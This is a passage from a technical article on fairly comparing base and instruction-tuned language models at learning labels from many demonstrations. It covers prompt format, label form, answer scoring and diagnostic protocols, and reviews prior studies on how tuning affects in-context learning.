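The tuned model scored higher at every prompt length. Each score is based on 2,500 test questions, so a lead of 6 or 7 points is too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. But the base model improved slightly more, by about 15 points compared with 12.6 for the tuned model. With the longest prompt, the tuned model made 44% fewer errors than with the shortest, and the base model made about 43% fewer.

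An average over five datasets could conceal a collapse on one of them, so it is worth checking whether the base model could have done as badly on Banking77 here as it did for Upasani and colleagues. Suppose it had scored at chance, 1.3%, with the shortest prompt. To bring the average to 64%, its accuracy on the other four datasets would have had to be

$$\frac{5 \times 64 - 1.3}{4} \approx 80\%$$

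The tuned model averaged 71.3% over all five. By the same calculation for the longest prompt, a base model scoring 35.9% on Banking77 would have needed to average just over 90% on the other four, while the tuned model averaged 83.9% overall. A base model that trailed on average is unlikely to have been that strong on everything except bank questions, so it probably did much better on Banking77 in this benchmark than in the original experiment.

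One plausible reason is that numbered labels take away the tuned model's head start, which in the original experiment was 43% before it had seen any demonstrations. Neither model can guess from an instruction that a lost card is number 41, so both start from nothing. If much of the original gap came from understanding the instruction and the label names, numbered labels should shrink it.

Numbers may also have made it easier for the base model to give a valid answer. There is only one usual way to write 41, so a model is unlikely to lose points for its wording. This would matter a great deal if invalid labels caused the 33.9% and 35.9%. Yen and colleagues did not run the same models with the original label names, so their results can't separate this explanation from the loss of the head start. Either way, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B can learn a large set of arbitrary labels from demonstrations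 nearly as well as the tuned version.

### Demonstrations that only show the format

The benchmark contains further evidence that a base model's score can depend on whether the prompt shows the form of the answer. In six other kinds of task, such as answering questions about a novel or ranking search results, Yen and colleagues used demonstrations only to show the answer format. They tested several models with no demonstrations and with two, in prompts of 128K tokens, and averaged the scores over three runs.

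In one task, the prompt contains a long list of random keys and values, and the model has to return the value for a given key. Adding two demonstrations, which contain no information about the right value, raised the base Llama 3.1 8B from 77.3% to 98.0%, while the tuned version stayed at about 96%. The tuned model was 19 points ahead without demonstrations and slightly behind with two. The base model could evidently already find the value, but needed the examples to recognise what the task was or how to respond.

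Format did not always limit the models' scores. On factual questions whose answers were in the prompt, two demonstrations changed each version's score by less than a point. On ranking search results, they raised the base model's score from 0.1 to 7.5 and the tuned model's from 5.4 to 13.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Both models improved by about the same amount but remained very weak at the task.

Tuning helped Llama 3.1 8B more on average across the benchmark's seven categories than it did on in-context learning. At 128K tokens, the base model averaged 35.6 overall and the tuned model 47.0. The tuned 8B model even beat the base 70B model on most tasks. Learning labels from demonstrations is therefore one of the areas where the base 8B model came closest to its tuned counterpart.

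### Whether heavy tuning does harm

Yen and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that heavy instruction tuning might make a model worse at learning from demonstrations. They found that open models often beat commercial ones on in-context learning, despite lagging behind them on most of the benchmark, and suggest that the commercial models may have been tuned more heavily. The table shows some of the scores behind this idea.

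| Model | Access | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | open | 81.0% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B 1M | open | 79.8% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 71.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B 1M | open | 70.8% | 57.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | commercial | 82.6% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | commercial | 78.7% | 82.0% | 79.4% |
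| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | commercial | 87.1% | 89.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | commercial | 79.9% | 75.8% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 | commercial | 80.8% | 76.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | commercial | 74.2% | 56.6% | 28.1% |

At 128K tokens, Jamba and the larger Qwen beat every commercial model, and four of the commercial models did much worse than a tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters. But these scores give little support to the proposed explanation, because every model in the table is tuned and the makers of the commercial ones have not published how much tuning they did. The open and commercial models also differ in many other ways.

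The scores on shorter prompts also suggest that tuning isn't the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at 8K, 16K and 32K tokens, which would be surprising if tuning had damaged its ability to learn from examples. The May and August versions of GPT-4o differ by 38 points at 128K tokens but by less than 3 at 8K. Among the open models, the two Qwen models both have million-token context windows, but as prompts get longer, one rises to 90.5% and the other falls to 47.1%. The scores differ mostly because some models handle long prompts better than others.

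Claude scored low on the benchmark because it often answered the customer's question directly and left out the label, as Yen and colleagues found when they read its outputs. Answering the question is natural for an assistant, but it is wrong when the task is to sort questions by label. Tuning may have caused this by changing the form of Claude's answers, in which case the low scores would not show that it had learned less from the demonstrations. Base models can lose points in the same way when they invent labels.

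The benchmark's only direct comparison between base and tuned versions of one model is for Llama 3.1 8B, and the tuned version does better. Heavier tuning than Llama's might still do harm, but testing that would require several versions of one model that differ only in how much they were tuned.

The table below sets the main results beside the original experiment.

| Study | Models | Demonstrations | Scoring | Result |
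| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upasani and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base and tuned | 3,850 and 5,390 | Banking77 accuracy; share of invalid labels not reported | base 33.9% and 35.9%, tuned 80.8% and 82.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | base models against their tuned versions | three or more examples of an assistant's replies | grades from a stronger model on MT-Bench | tuned versions stayed ahead |
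| Bertsch and colleagues | base Llama 2 7B with long windows; tuned Mistral 7B | up to 1,750 | Banking77 accuracy with constrained decoding | base 82.4% and 88.1%, tuned 86.8% |
| Li and colleagues | eleven open models described as base models | 77 to 385 | Banking77 accuracy with unrestricted output | at 385, three models at 64% to 77% and six at 1.2% or less |
| Yen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base and tuned | as many as fit in 8K to 128K tokens | average accuracy on five datasets with numbered labels | base about 64% rising to just under 80%, tuned 71.3% rising to 83.9% |

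## How to compare a base and a tuned model fairly

Upasani and colleagues measured a gap of 46 points between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, while Yen and colleagues measured about 4 points between the same two models on prompts of the same length. The difference must come from the datasets, the prompts or the scoring. Anyone who runs such a comparison must choose the prompt's format and length, the form of the labels, how a program reads the answer and where the answer ends, and how many sets of demonstrations and test questions to use. A poor choice on any of these can create or hide a gap.

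### Why identical prompts can be unfair

Giving both models exactly the same text does not guarantee a fair comparison, because that text can be typical input for one model and unusual input for the other. This caution applies to the conditions that Upasani and colleagues describe as "identical".

A tuned model normally receives its input through a chat template, which adds special tokens and gives each message a role, such as system or user, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A base model has had little or no training on those tokens, so they are noise around the demonstrations. A bare list of questions and labels resembles text that a base model saw in pretraining, but a chat model has trained mostly on requests and may answer the last question instead of labeling it.

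The fair comparison therefore depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to use should give each one its best format. Someone who wants to know how tuning changed the weights should give both models the same plain text, then also run the tuned model in its chat format to see how much worse it performs with plain text. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, switches the chat template on and off for the same reason.

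Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, ran all three conditions on Google's Gemma 3 27B, asking for the areas of 100 places. The base model completed sentences such as "The area of X is" and got 88% right. The tuned model got 58% right with the same kind of prompt and 59% through its chat interface. The gap of 29 points splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{88 - 59}_{\text{whole gap}} = \underbrace{(88 - 58)}_{\text{same format, different weights}} + \underbrace{(58 - 59)}_{\text{same weights, different format}}$$

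The format accounts for almost none of this gap. For another pair, Mistral Nemo, the 8-point gap splits into 5 and 3 points, but with 100 questions neither part is clearly different from zero. Upasani and colleagues do not say whether their tuned model used its chat template, so nobody can split their gap this way.

### Prompt format

In a chat template, the demonstrations can all go in one user message, or each can become a short exchange, with the question as a user message and the label as the assistant's reply. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared the two arrangements using two solved examples and 2,365 school science questions. The ranges below cover four wordings of the instruction.

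| Model | No examples | Two examples in the same message | Two examples as earlier exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.1–88.3% | 36.6–78.2% | 89.3–89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.9–69.3% | 26.8–40.5% | 71.9–74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 65.3–70.4% | 46.3–59.2% | 72.9–73.6% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86.0–87.1% | 87.6–88.0% | 87.9–88.2% |

In the middle column, examples lower the scores of three of these four models, but the examples helped or did no harm when they were formatted as a conversation. Only the option letters were scored, so the low figures do not come from answers outside the list. Instead, the format made the models choose wrong options more often. It also changed how two models ranked, since Qwen2 1.5B trailed Llama 3.2 3B by 3.8 points without examples but led by 16.6 with two examples in the same message.

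Results from other studies differ on which format is best. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that three Qwen models did about 6% to 8% better at calling software tools when the conversation history was split into separate messages instead of given as one block. But in *Watch and Learn* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, the model without special training did best with everything in one message. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports higher accuracy for all six of its models without a chat template. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that even the choice between the system message and the user message affects tuned models.

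Prompt format can have a milder effect on a comparison between base and tuned models. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well models' preferences match a reference ordering. The tuned Qwen2.5 models beat their base versions at every size, both with plain text and with the chat template, but the template made the margin statistic much larger for the tuned 3B and 7B models. A comparison in only one format may therefore show correctly which model scores higher but misstate the size of the difference.

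No format is a safe default, so it is best to try several on a small set of questions and keep the best one for each model. These questions must not appear in the final test. Plain text is the natural format to start with for a base model, while a tuned model is worth testing with plain text, a single message and separate exchanges. Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they scored, and they warn that this makes the scores a little too high, especially for models whose results vary a lot between wordings.

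Formatting demonstrations as separate exchanges also uses more of the context window. In Llama's format, each message has about five tokens of markup, so the two messages in an exchange add about ten tokens to a bank demonstration that otherwise takes about 24. A window that holds 5,390 demonstrations in one message would hold roughly 4,000 as separate exchanges. Li and Ni used only two examples, so their result may not apply to prompts of that size.

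A written instruction makes the test more like real use, but it can give a tuned model a head start. The tuned Llama, for example, scored 43% before it had any demonstrations. When Lim and Lim (2025) removed the instruction from multiple-choice questions in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, the average accuracy of tuned models fell by 2.6 to 8.5 points on the harder of two benchmarks, depending on how the options were labelled. Both models should therefore be tested with and without the instruction.

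The separator between demonstrations can matter more than either of these choices. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the Banking77 intents with arbitrary labels such as "class_00" and varied only the separator, a single character. The accuracy of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B ranged from about 20% with a space to about 80% with a line break. That difference is larger than the gap that Upasani and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning. On a general knowledge test, scores with the best and worst of 30 separators differed by 18 to 29 points for three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and still by 16 points for a Llama model with 70 billion.

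Su and colleagues recommend a line break or an exclamation mark, and found that naming the separator in the prompt raised average accuracy. They tested no base models, so it is unclear whether a bad separator hurts the base or the tuned model more. Repeating the comparison with a different separator is an easy check. If the gap between the two models changes by more than a few points, it partly reflects the choice of separator.

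### Label form

Meaningful labels match real use, while numbers or other arbitrary symbols keep a model from relying on its prior. The choice of labels can also change which model scores higher for reasons unrelated to learning.

Lim and Lim gave models the same multiple-choice questions with the options marked by letters, digits or Roman numerals. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right symbol. For some models they also tested the base version. The table gives the tuned model's lead over the base model, in percentage points.

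| Model | Demonstrations | Letters | Digits | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 0 | +4.6 | +8.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 8B | 3 | +13.6 | −9.2 | +10.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 0 | +13.9 | +1.0 | +30.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 3 | +27.0 | +0.7 | +16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | +8.0 | −0.1 | +6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

With three demonstrations, tuning appears to help Llama by 13.6 points or harm it by 9.2, depending on whether the options are labeled A, B, C or 1, 2, 3. Qwen's 27-point lead with letters almost disappears with digits. Lim and Lim compressed the models to four bits per weight to fit them on one graphics card, which may have made them more erratic, but a 27-point difference is too large to ignore.

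Digits seem to work well as labels because models reliably produce them. Across 20 tuned models without demonstrations, 98.8% of answers were permitted labels when the options were digits, against 51.2% when they were letters. Running the comparison with both the real label names and numbers is therefore worthwhile. If the tuned model scores higher only with the real names, its lead comes from its prior or from writing the names correctly. A score well above chance on randomly assigned numbers without demonstrations suggests a mistake, such as an answer leaking into the prompt.

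### Reading the answer

The simplest method is to let the model write freely and require its answer to match the label exactly. This suits an application that will work the same way, but it marks a correct choice wrong if the wording differs from the label. Accepting any answer that contains the right label is more forgiving, but it can mark wrong answers correct. Banking77, for example, has an intent called "exchange rate" and another called "card payment wrong exchange rate", so a model that answers with the second would be marked correct when the right label is the first.

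Constrained decoding keeps differences in wording from affecting the comparison, but the program commits to one token at a time. If several intents begin with "card", it may choose "card" because their combined probability is high, even if the most probable label begins with another word. Calculating the probability of each complete label after the prompt and taking the highest avoids this. But longer labels tend to get lower probabilities, because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for length, sometimes too much. Numbered labels mostly avoid both problems.

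A fair comparison has to measure likelihood after the full prompt. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned multiple-choice answers into separate statements and checked whether each of 95 models gave the true statement the highest likelihood. Instruction tuning hardly changed these scores, though it clearly raised accuracy when the models were prompted with the questions. In a check on 51 models, scoring the options after the original question gave the same pattern as prompting. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, was informative for base models and unreliable for tuned ones. Scoring the base model by likelihood and the tuned model by its written answers would therefore compare two different things.

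With free text, the program also has to find where the answer ends. A tuned model usually ends its answer with a special token. A base model often continues after "card lost" with another customer's question. If the program compares the whole output with the correct label, it marks these answers wrong even when the label is right. Khalil and Mourad cut their base model's output at the first line break, which solves the problem. The same rule can ruin a tuned model's score if the model writes "Here is the intent:" and puts the label on the next line. A low token limit causes similar errors by cutting long labels short. Reading fifty raw answers from each model is usually enough to find these mistakes.

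### Valid answers and correct answers

Accuracy is the share of valid answers multiplied by the accuracy among them. The base Llama's 33.9% on Banking77 could therefore mean that 40% of its answers were valid and 85% of those were correct, or that all were valid and 34% were correct. Both splits are hypothetical, since Upasani and colleagues did not publish the share of valid answers. Invalid answers call for constrained decoding, numbered labels or a better stopping rule, while valid but wrong answers call for more relevant demonstrations, fine-tuning or another model.

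Lim and Lim measured both shares, and their figures for a tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters show how misleading overall accuracy can be. The last column is accuracy divided by the valid share, and it is approximate because they averaged accuracy over subjects.

| Labels | Demonstrations | Valid answers | Accuracy | Accuracy among valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 0 | 15.0% | 8.4% | about 56% |
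| Letters | 3 | 79.1% | 34.9% | about 44% |
| Digits | 0 | 99.8% | 39.4% | about 39% |
| Digits | 3 | 99.7% | 25.8% | about 26% |

Three demonstrations quadrupled the model's accuracy with letters, entirely because more of its answers were valid. They made its choices worse with digits, where nearly every answer was already valid.

Accuracy under constrained decoding has to be measured in a constrained run, because the last column does not predict it. A model may give valid answers mainly to the easier questions, which would explain why accuracy among valid letter answers fell from 56% to 44% as more answers became valid. In the illustration with 40% valid answers, forcing the rest to be valid could give an accuracy anywhere from 34%, if they were all wrong, to 94%, if they were all right.

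Format can hide a base model's ability. In Yen and colleagues' task of finding a value in a long list, two demonstrations raised the base Llama 3.1 8B's score from 77.3% to 98.0%. The smaller base Llama 3.2 3B rose from 30.3% to 54.0%, while its tuned version gained about 5 points.

Format can hide a tuned model's ability too. On questions about novels, scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, the base Llama 3.1 8B led the tuned version 36.1 to 29.1 without demonstrations but trailed it 36.6 to 37.9 with two. Demonstrations can also lower a score, as when the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 36.7% on the list task. A fair comparison therefore needs results at more than one number of demonstrations.

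### Prompt length

Both models need to have been trained on texts as long as the longest prompt, and the advertised context window is not always a reliable guide to this. If a prompt nearly fills the window, adding a chat template can push it over the limit. Some software then cuts off the beginning or end without warning, which may remove the test question. A sudden fall in accuracy at the longest setting is a reason to count the tokens.

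Developers often check long-context ability by asking a model to retrieve a fact from a long text, but the result can be a poor guide to how well the model learns from demonstrations. In Yen and colleagues' benchmark, the tuned Mistral Nemo fell from 99.9% to 14.6% on retrieval as prompts grew from 8K to 128K tokens, while its accuracy at learning labels from demonstrations rose from 68.6% to 84.0%. Qwen2.5 7B 1M still scored 86.0% on retrieval at 128K, but its label accuracy had fallen to 47.1%.

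A better check uses the classification task itself. It repeats a set of one demonstration per label, shuffled each time, until the prompt is as long as the one under test. This adds length but no new information, so if accuracy is lower than with a single copy of the set, the extra length is probably the cause.

### Draws and test questions

Accuracy depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains and on their order. Upasani and colleagues varied both at once in their ten runs, so we can't tell how much of their standard deviation of 2.9 points at 50 shots per class comes from each. Ten runs could separate the two effects if they used five selections in two orders each. With that standard deviation, the average of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Both models should get the same selections and orders, so that a lucky draw helps both.

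More test questions do nothing about an unlucky draw, but they reduce the error from the questions themselves. When both models answer the same *n* questions and exactly one of them is right on a share *d*, the standard error of a small gap is about

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

If the models differ in this way on 20% of questions, the standard error is 2.0 points with 500 questions and 0.8 with all 3,080 in Banking77. Five hundred questions are enough to confirm a 10-point gap, but a 2-point gap needs the full test set. The demonstrations stay the same for every question in a run, so a program can process them once and reuse the result. Ten runs of 500 questions then require processing the long list ten times rather than 5,000.

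Averaging over draws is sensible, but averaging over formats can hide changes in which model does better. Li and Ni found 16 pairs of models whose ranking reversed between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with two. Combining the two settings still produced a single winner for 15 of those pairs. Papers should therefore report results separately for each format and number of demonstrations.

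### A protocol for finding the cause of a low score

The following test works on any base and tuned pair. The numbers are for Banking77.

1. Choose each model's format on 100 questions that will not appear in the test. Replace the label names with random numbers.
2. Build a short prompt with 77 demonstrations, one per label, in random order.
3. Build a long repeated prompt with the same 77 demonstrations 50 times over, reshuffled each time.
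4. Build a long varied prompt with 3,850 different demonstrations, mixed together and including the original 77.
5. Run both models on 500 test questions with each prompt. Score every run once with free text and once with constrained decoding, and record the share of valid answers.
6. Add a copying check like that of Bertsch and colleagues, with each test question and its correct label at a random position in the short prompt.
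7. Repeat everything with several selections and orders, using the same ones for both models.

The results should be read in the order of the table, because a format problem can look like any of the others.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model fails the copying check even with constrained decoding | format failure in the prompt | another template, separator or arrangement of the demonstrations |
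| Free text scores far below constrained decoding | format failure in the answer | constrained decoding or a different stopping rule |
| Constrained accuracy falls from the short prompt to the long repeated one | context-length failure | a shorter prompt with demonstrations similar to the question, or a model trained on longer texts |
| Constrained accuracy holds up in the long repeated prompt but hardly improves in the long varied one | learning failure | fine-tuning or another model |

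A model that does very well with the short prompt has little room to improve, so the last row applies only when its accuracy with that prompt is low. Repetition may also disturb a model in ways that ordinary long prompts do not. If accuracy falls with the repeated prompt but rises with the varied one, length is not the cause of the drop.

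## What instruction tuning could teach a model about using demonstrations

Upasani and colleagues suggest that their 46-point gap arises because instruction tuning helps a model interpret demonstrations. Two groups showed in 2021 that further training can do this, because models use demonstrations better after being trained on them directly. But ordinary instruction tuning may include little training of this kind, and there are simpler explanations for a tuned model's lead. Tuning may mainly teach a model to answer in the right form, or bring out abilities that the base model already has.

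### Training on demonstrations directly

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, took GPT-2 Large, a base model with 770 million parameters, and trained it further on sequences of solved examples. At each step they picked a task at random, drew *k* + 1 of its examples and put them in a row. Training then raised the probability of the last answer, given everything before it:

$$\max_\theta \; \log p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

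A model uses this same probability whenever it answers from demonstrations, but here training adjusts θ to increase it. Because the task keeps changing, the model gains most from learning skills that work across tasks, such as inferring an answer from the earlier examples.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, developed almost the same method at the same time. They also put a written instruction before the examples, so a short training sequence could look like this:

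```
Is the comment positive?
Good movie! yes
Bad movie!
```

Training makes "no" more probable as the next word.

Min and colleagues measured the effect by giving GPT-2 sixteen demonstrations of tasks that were not in its training set. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after training. The figures in brackets are for the least helpful of five sets of demonstrations.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Before | After |
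| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| datasets with many examples | datasets with few examples | 38.2 (35.3) | 43.3 (41.7) |
| classification | other classification | 37.4 (33.9) | 43.4 (39.9) |
| question answering | other question answering | 40.1 (38.7) | 46.0 (44.8) |
| everything except inference | inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 34.0 (28.3) | 49.0 (44.8) |
| everything except classification | classification | 37.4 (33.9) | 38.1 (31.8) |
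| everything except question answering | question answering | 40.1 (38.7) | 38.5 (36.8) |
| everything except paraphrase | paraphrase (do two sentences mean the same?) | 33.7 (33.1) | 33.1 (33.1) |

Every test took the most probable permitted label as the model's answer, so no answer could be invalid. The gains therefore reflect better choices of label, and are stronger evidence of a trainable skill than most comparisons of base and tuned models. But the skill did not always carry over to kinds of task left out of training, where the model gained 15 points on inference but gained almost nothing or got worse on the other three. A variant that scored each label by how probable it made the input did better, gaining between 1 and 15 points in all seven settings.

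Training helped much more when the tasks were varied. The model scored 45.6 after training on 13 tasks of many kinds, but 38.8 after training on 13 tasks limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech, barely above the untrained model's 38.2.

Min and colleagues also added written instructions on a smaller set of 12 test tasks. With an instruction and 16 demonstrations, the untrained GPT-2 rose from 34.5 to 45.2, while the trained model reached 43.2 under the same conditions. The better variant reached 46.9. Even a small base model from 2019 could therefore make good use of an instruction alongside examples, which is one of the abilities Upasani and colleagues attribute to tuning.

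### Stability across examples and orders

Direct training also made results depend less on the particular demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 with five demonstrations on yes/no tasks that differed from the training tasks. Their score measures how well a model ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases, and guessing gives 50. They reported variances, and the table gives the square roots.

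| | Medium, before | Medium, after | Large, before | Large, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 57.8 | 67.4 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Standard deviation from the order of examples | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation from the choice of examples | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models became less sensitive to the choice and order of demonstrations because training varied both. This is plausible, and it would explain why the effect of order shrank most, because order carries no information about these tasks, so a model can learn to ignore it.

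Most of the improvement did not depend on demonstrations, however. GPT-2 Large scored 51.0 with an instruction alone and 66.3 after training on instructions without examples. Including five examples in both training and testing added another 3.5 points, compared with the 7.3 points that five examples had added before instruction tuning.

### What later work changed

These experiments used small models, with at most 5 demonstrations in one case and 32 in the other, because GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) applies the same idea at a scale closer to many-shot prompting. Its developers continued a language model's pretraining on millions of synthetic prediction tasks with up to 1,024 examples each. Accuracy then rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024. They did this because general-purpose language models struggle to learn from many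 examples on standard machine-learning tasks, so general training evidently leaves room for improvement.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested how well such practice transfers to new tasks. They had a language model rewrite ordinary documents as short exercises, each with a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that can be answered only from that definition. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on these exercises and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original documents. Both copies then classified texts using demonstrations with made-up labels. Training on the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on a set of questions, 17.2 on encyclopedia entries and 3.7 on forum posts, although none of these datasets appeared in training.

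The benefit was narrow, and the same exercises lowered scores by a few points on a set of reasoning tasks that also depend on information in the prompt. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, to combine made-up word endings according to rules in the prompt. The models became nearly perfect at this but did not improve overall on other tasks that require combining rules, and Llama got worse at one of them. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to follow the labels in a prompt, but only if the training data include similar exercises.

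### Mixing prompts with and without examples

Instruction-tuning data can contain demonstrations too. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's 3-billion-parameter T5 model on more than 1,800 tasks. Some of their training prompts had only an instruction, while others also had a few solved examples. They then repeated the training without the prompts that contained examples.

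| Test | Mixed training, no examples in test | Mixed training, examples in test | Training without examples, none in test | Training without examples, examples in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks seen in training | 73.8 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 50.3 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks) | 26.2 | 39.3 | 27.6 | 30.8 |

After T5 was trained without examples, adding demonstrations to the prompt lowered its scores by 10.3 points on familiar tasks and 8.6 points on MMLU. On the third test, demonstrations still helped, but by 3 points instead of 13. This is the clearest evidence here that the contents of the tuning data affect how a model uses demonstrations, because the model and most of the training were the same. It also shows that instruction tuning does not automatically teach a model to use demonstrations, and that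 solved examples may interfere with the performance of a model tuned only on bare instructions.

Performance was best when anywhere from 10% to 90% of the training prompts contained examples. Including examples in just 5% also improved results on prompts without any, so developers had little reason to leave them out. But Longpre and colleagues used an older type of model that Google had pretrained mostly to fill gaps in text. A modern base model has had far more training in continuing patterns, so the effect could be smaller.

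### What ordinary tuning data contain

It is hard to say how much practice with demonstrations a typical chat model gets. Longpre and colleagues list 14 public tuning collections from 2020 to 2022, including their own, and six contain only prompts without examples. They also report that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on a mix of prompts with and without examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) describes two widely used open datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, as pairs of instructions and responses. Such pairs contain demonstrations only when the instruction happens to include them.

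Meta has not released the data it used to tune Llama 3.1. Its technical report divides the examples by subject and gives their average length, but not the number that contain demonstrations. Upasani and colleagues' proposed explanation therefore depends on a feature of the training data that outsiders cannot check.

Olmo 3 is easier to study because its fine-tuning data are public. *WildTrace* (2026) fine-tuned the 7B base model on the Olmo developers' instruction set, with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Researchers could remove every prompt with solved examples from that set, repeat the fine-tuning and test whether the model becomes worse at many-shot tasks. They could also study reinforcement learning separately, because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

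Olmo 3's midtraining included Flan data. If the developers kept the Flan prompts that contain examples, the "base" model had already been trained to use demonstrations before instruction tuning. A small gap between the base and tuned versions would then be weak evidence about whether such training works.

Tests of the older OLMo 2 7B provide some evidence on individual training stages. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) wrote prompts that listed names paired with tasks, added irrelevant text and asked which task belonged to one of the names. They counted an answer as correct if the right task scored higher than the other candidates, so the answer's wording didn't matter. The base model failed in 194 of 400 trials and the supervised fine-tuned version in 58. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the number of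 failures very little.

This suggests that supervised fine-tuning can make a model better at retrieving information from a prompt. But recalling a stated pair is simpler than labelling a new question, and base models don't always need fine-tuning to retrieve well. In Bertsch and colleagues' copying test, base Llama 2 models with long context windows averaged 98% to 99%.

### Practice with long prompts

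Tuning could also help a model use thousands of demonstrations by making it better at long prompts in general. According to Meta's report, the few long examples in Llama 3.1's fine-tuning data were synthetic questions, summaries and coding tasks based on long texts. Meta added them mainly to preserve the long-context ability that the model had gained in pretraining, which fine-tuning on short examples alone had damaged.

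The scores don't fit this explanation either. The gap Upasani and colleagues measured was widest at 385 demonstrations, which is only about 9,000 tokens, and the gap in Yen and colleagues' benchmark narrowed as prompts grew. If practice with long prompts were the main advantage, the gap should have widened with prompt length.

### Whether tuning mainly teaches the form of an answer

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) examines what a model loses if the instructions in its tuning data are uninformative or wrong. Kung and Peng fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks and tested it on 119 others. Normally each prompt contained a definition of the task and one or two examples.

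One model was tuned with only the list of permitted labels as the definition for classification tasks, and with no definition for tasks that require free text. A second model was tuned with the full definitions, but its training examples had wrong answers in the right form. Both models did about as well as a normally tuned one, although correct examples gave a slight advantage once there were 200 or more training items per task.

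They then compared the tuned model with random guessing. Training on a single item per task raised T5's accuracy on classification from 12.8% to 43%. A program that picked permitted labels at random got 42.6%. Over the same training, the share of valid answers rose from 27% to 97%. Dividing accuracy by the valid share gives

$$\frac{12.8}{27} \approx 47\% \text{ before tuning} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{43}{97} \approx 44\% \text{ after}$$

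The whole improvement therefore came from the model writing permitted labels. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so more training taught the model something else as well.

Constrained decoding also changed the ranking of two tuned models. T0, a model from another group, scored 34.0% with unrestricted output, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to permitted labels, it scored 51.3%, above their own model's 47.1%. They did not test the untuned T5 with the same restriction, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from format alone.

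The experiments with altered instructions show that tuning works without complete instructions, but they don't show that the model ignored the information it had. The model still had correct examples when the definition was missing, and it still had the definition when the examples were wrong. A model that made good use of either source could do well in both cases.

When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, scores fell, mostly on tasks that involve analogies. They fell even for the model that had trained on wrong examples. That training did not reward relying on how inputs were paired with answers, so the model's sensitivity to the pairing probably came from pretraining.

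Later evidence supports the idea that a model can favour the right answer before it can reliably produce it. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on their word-ending task at different points in pretraining. The model began to beat chance at picking the right form from four options after about 1.5 trillion tokens. It needed about 3.6 trillion before it could write the form without seeing the options.

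### Tuned models and base models with examples

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared a tuned model given only an instruction with a base model given examples. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on 20,000 items from 37 tasks, and matched each answer to the closest option so that small differences in wording would not count as errors. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 13B.

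| Task | In the tuning data? | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (inference) | yes | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | yes | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
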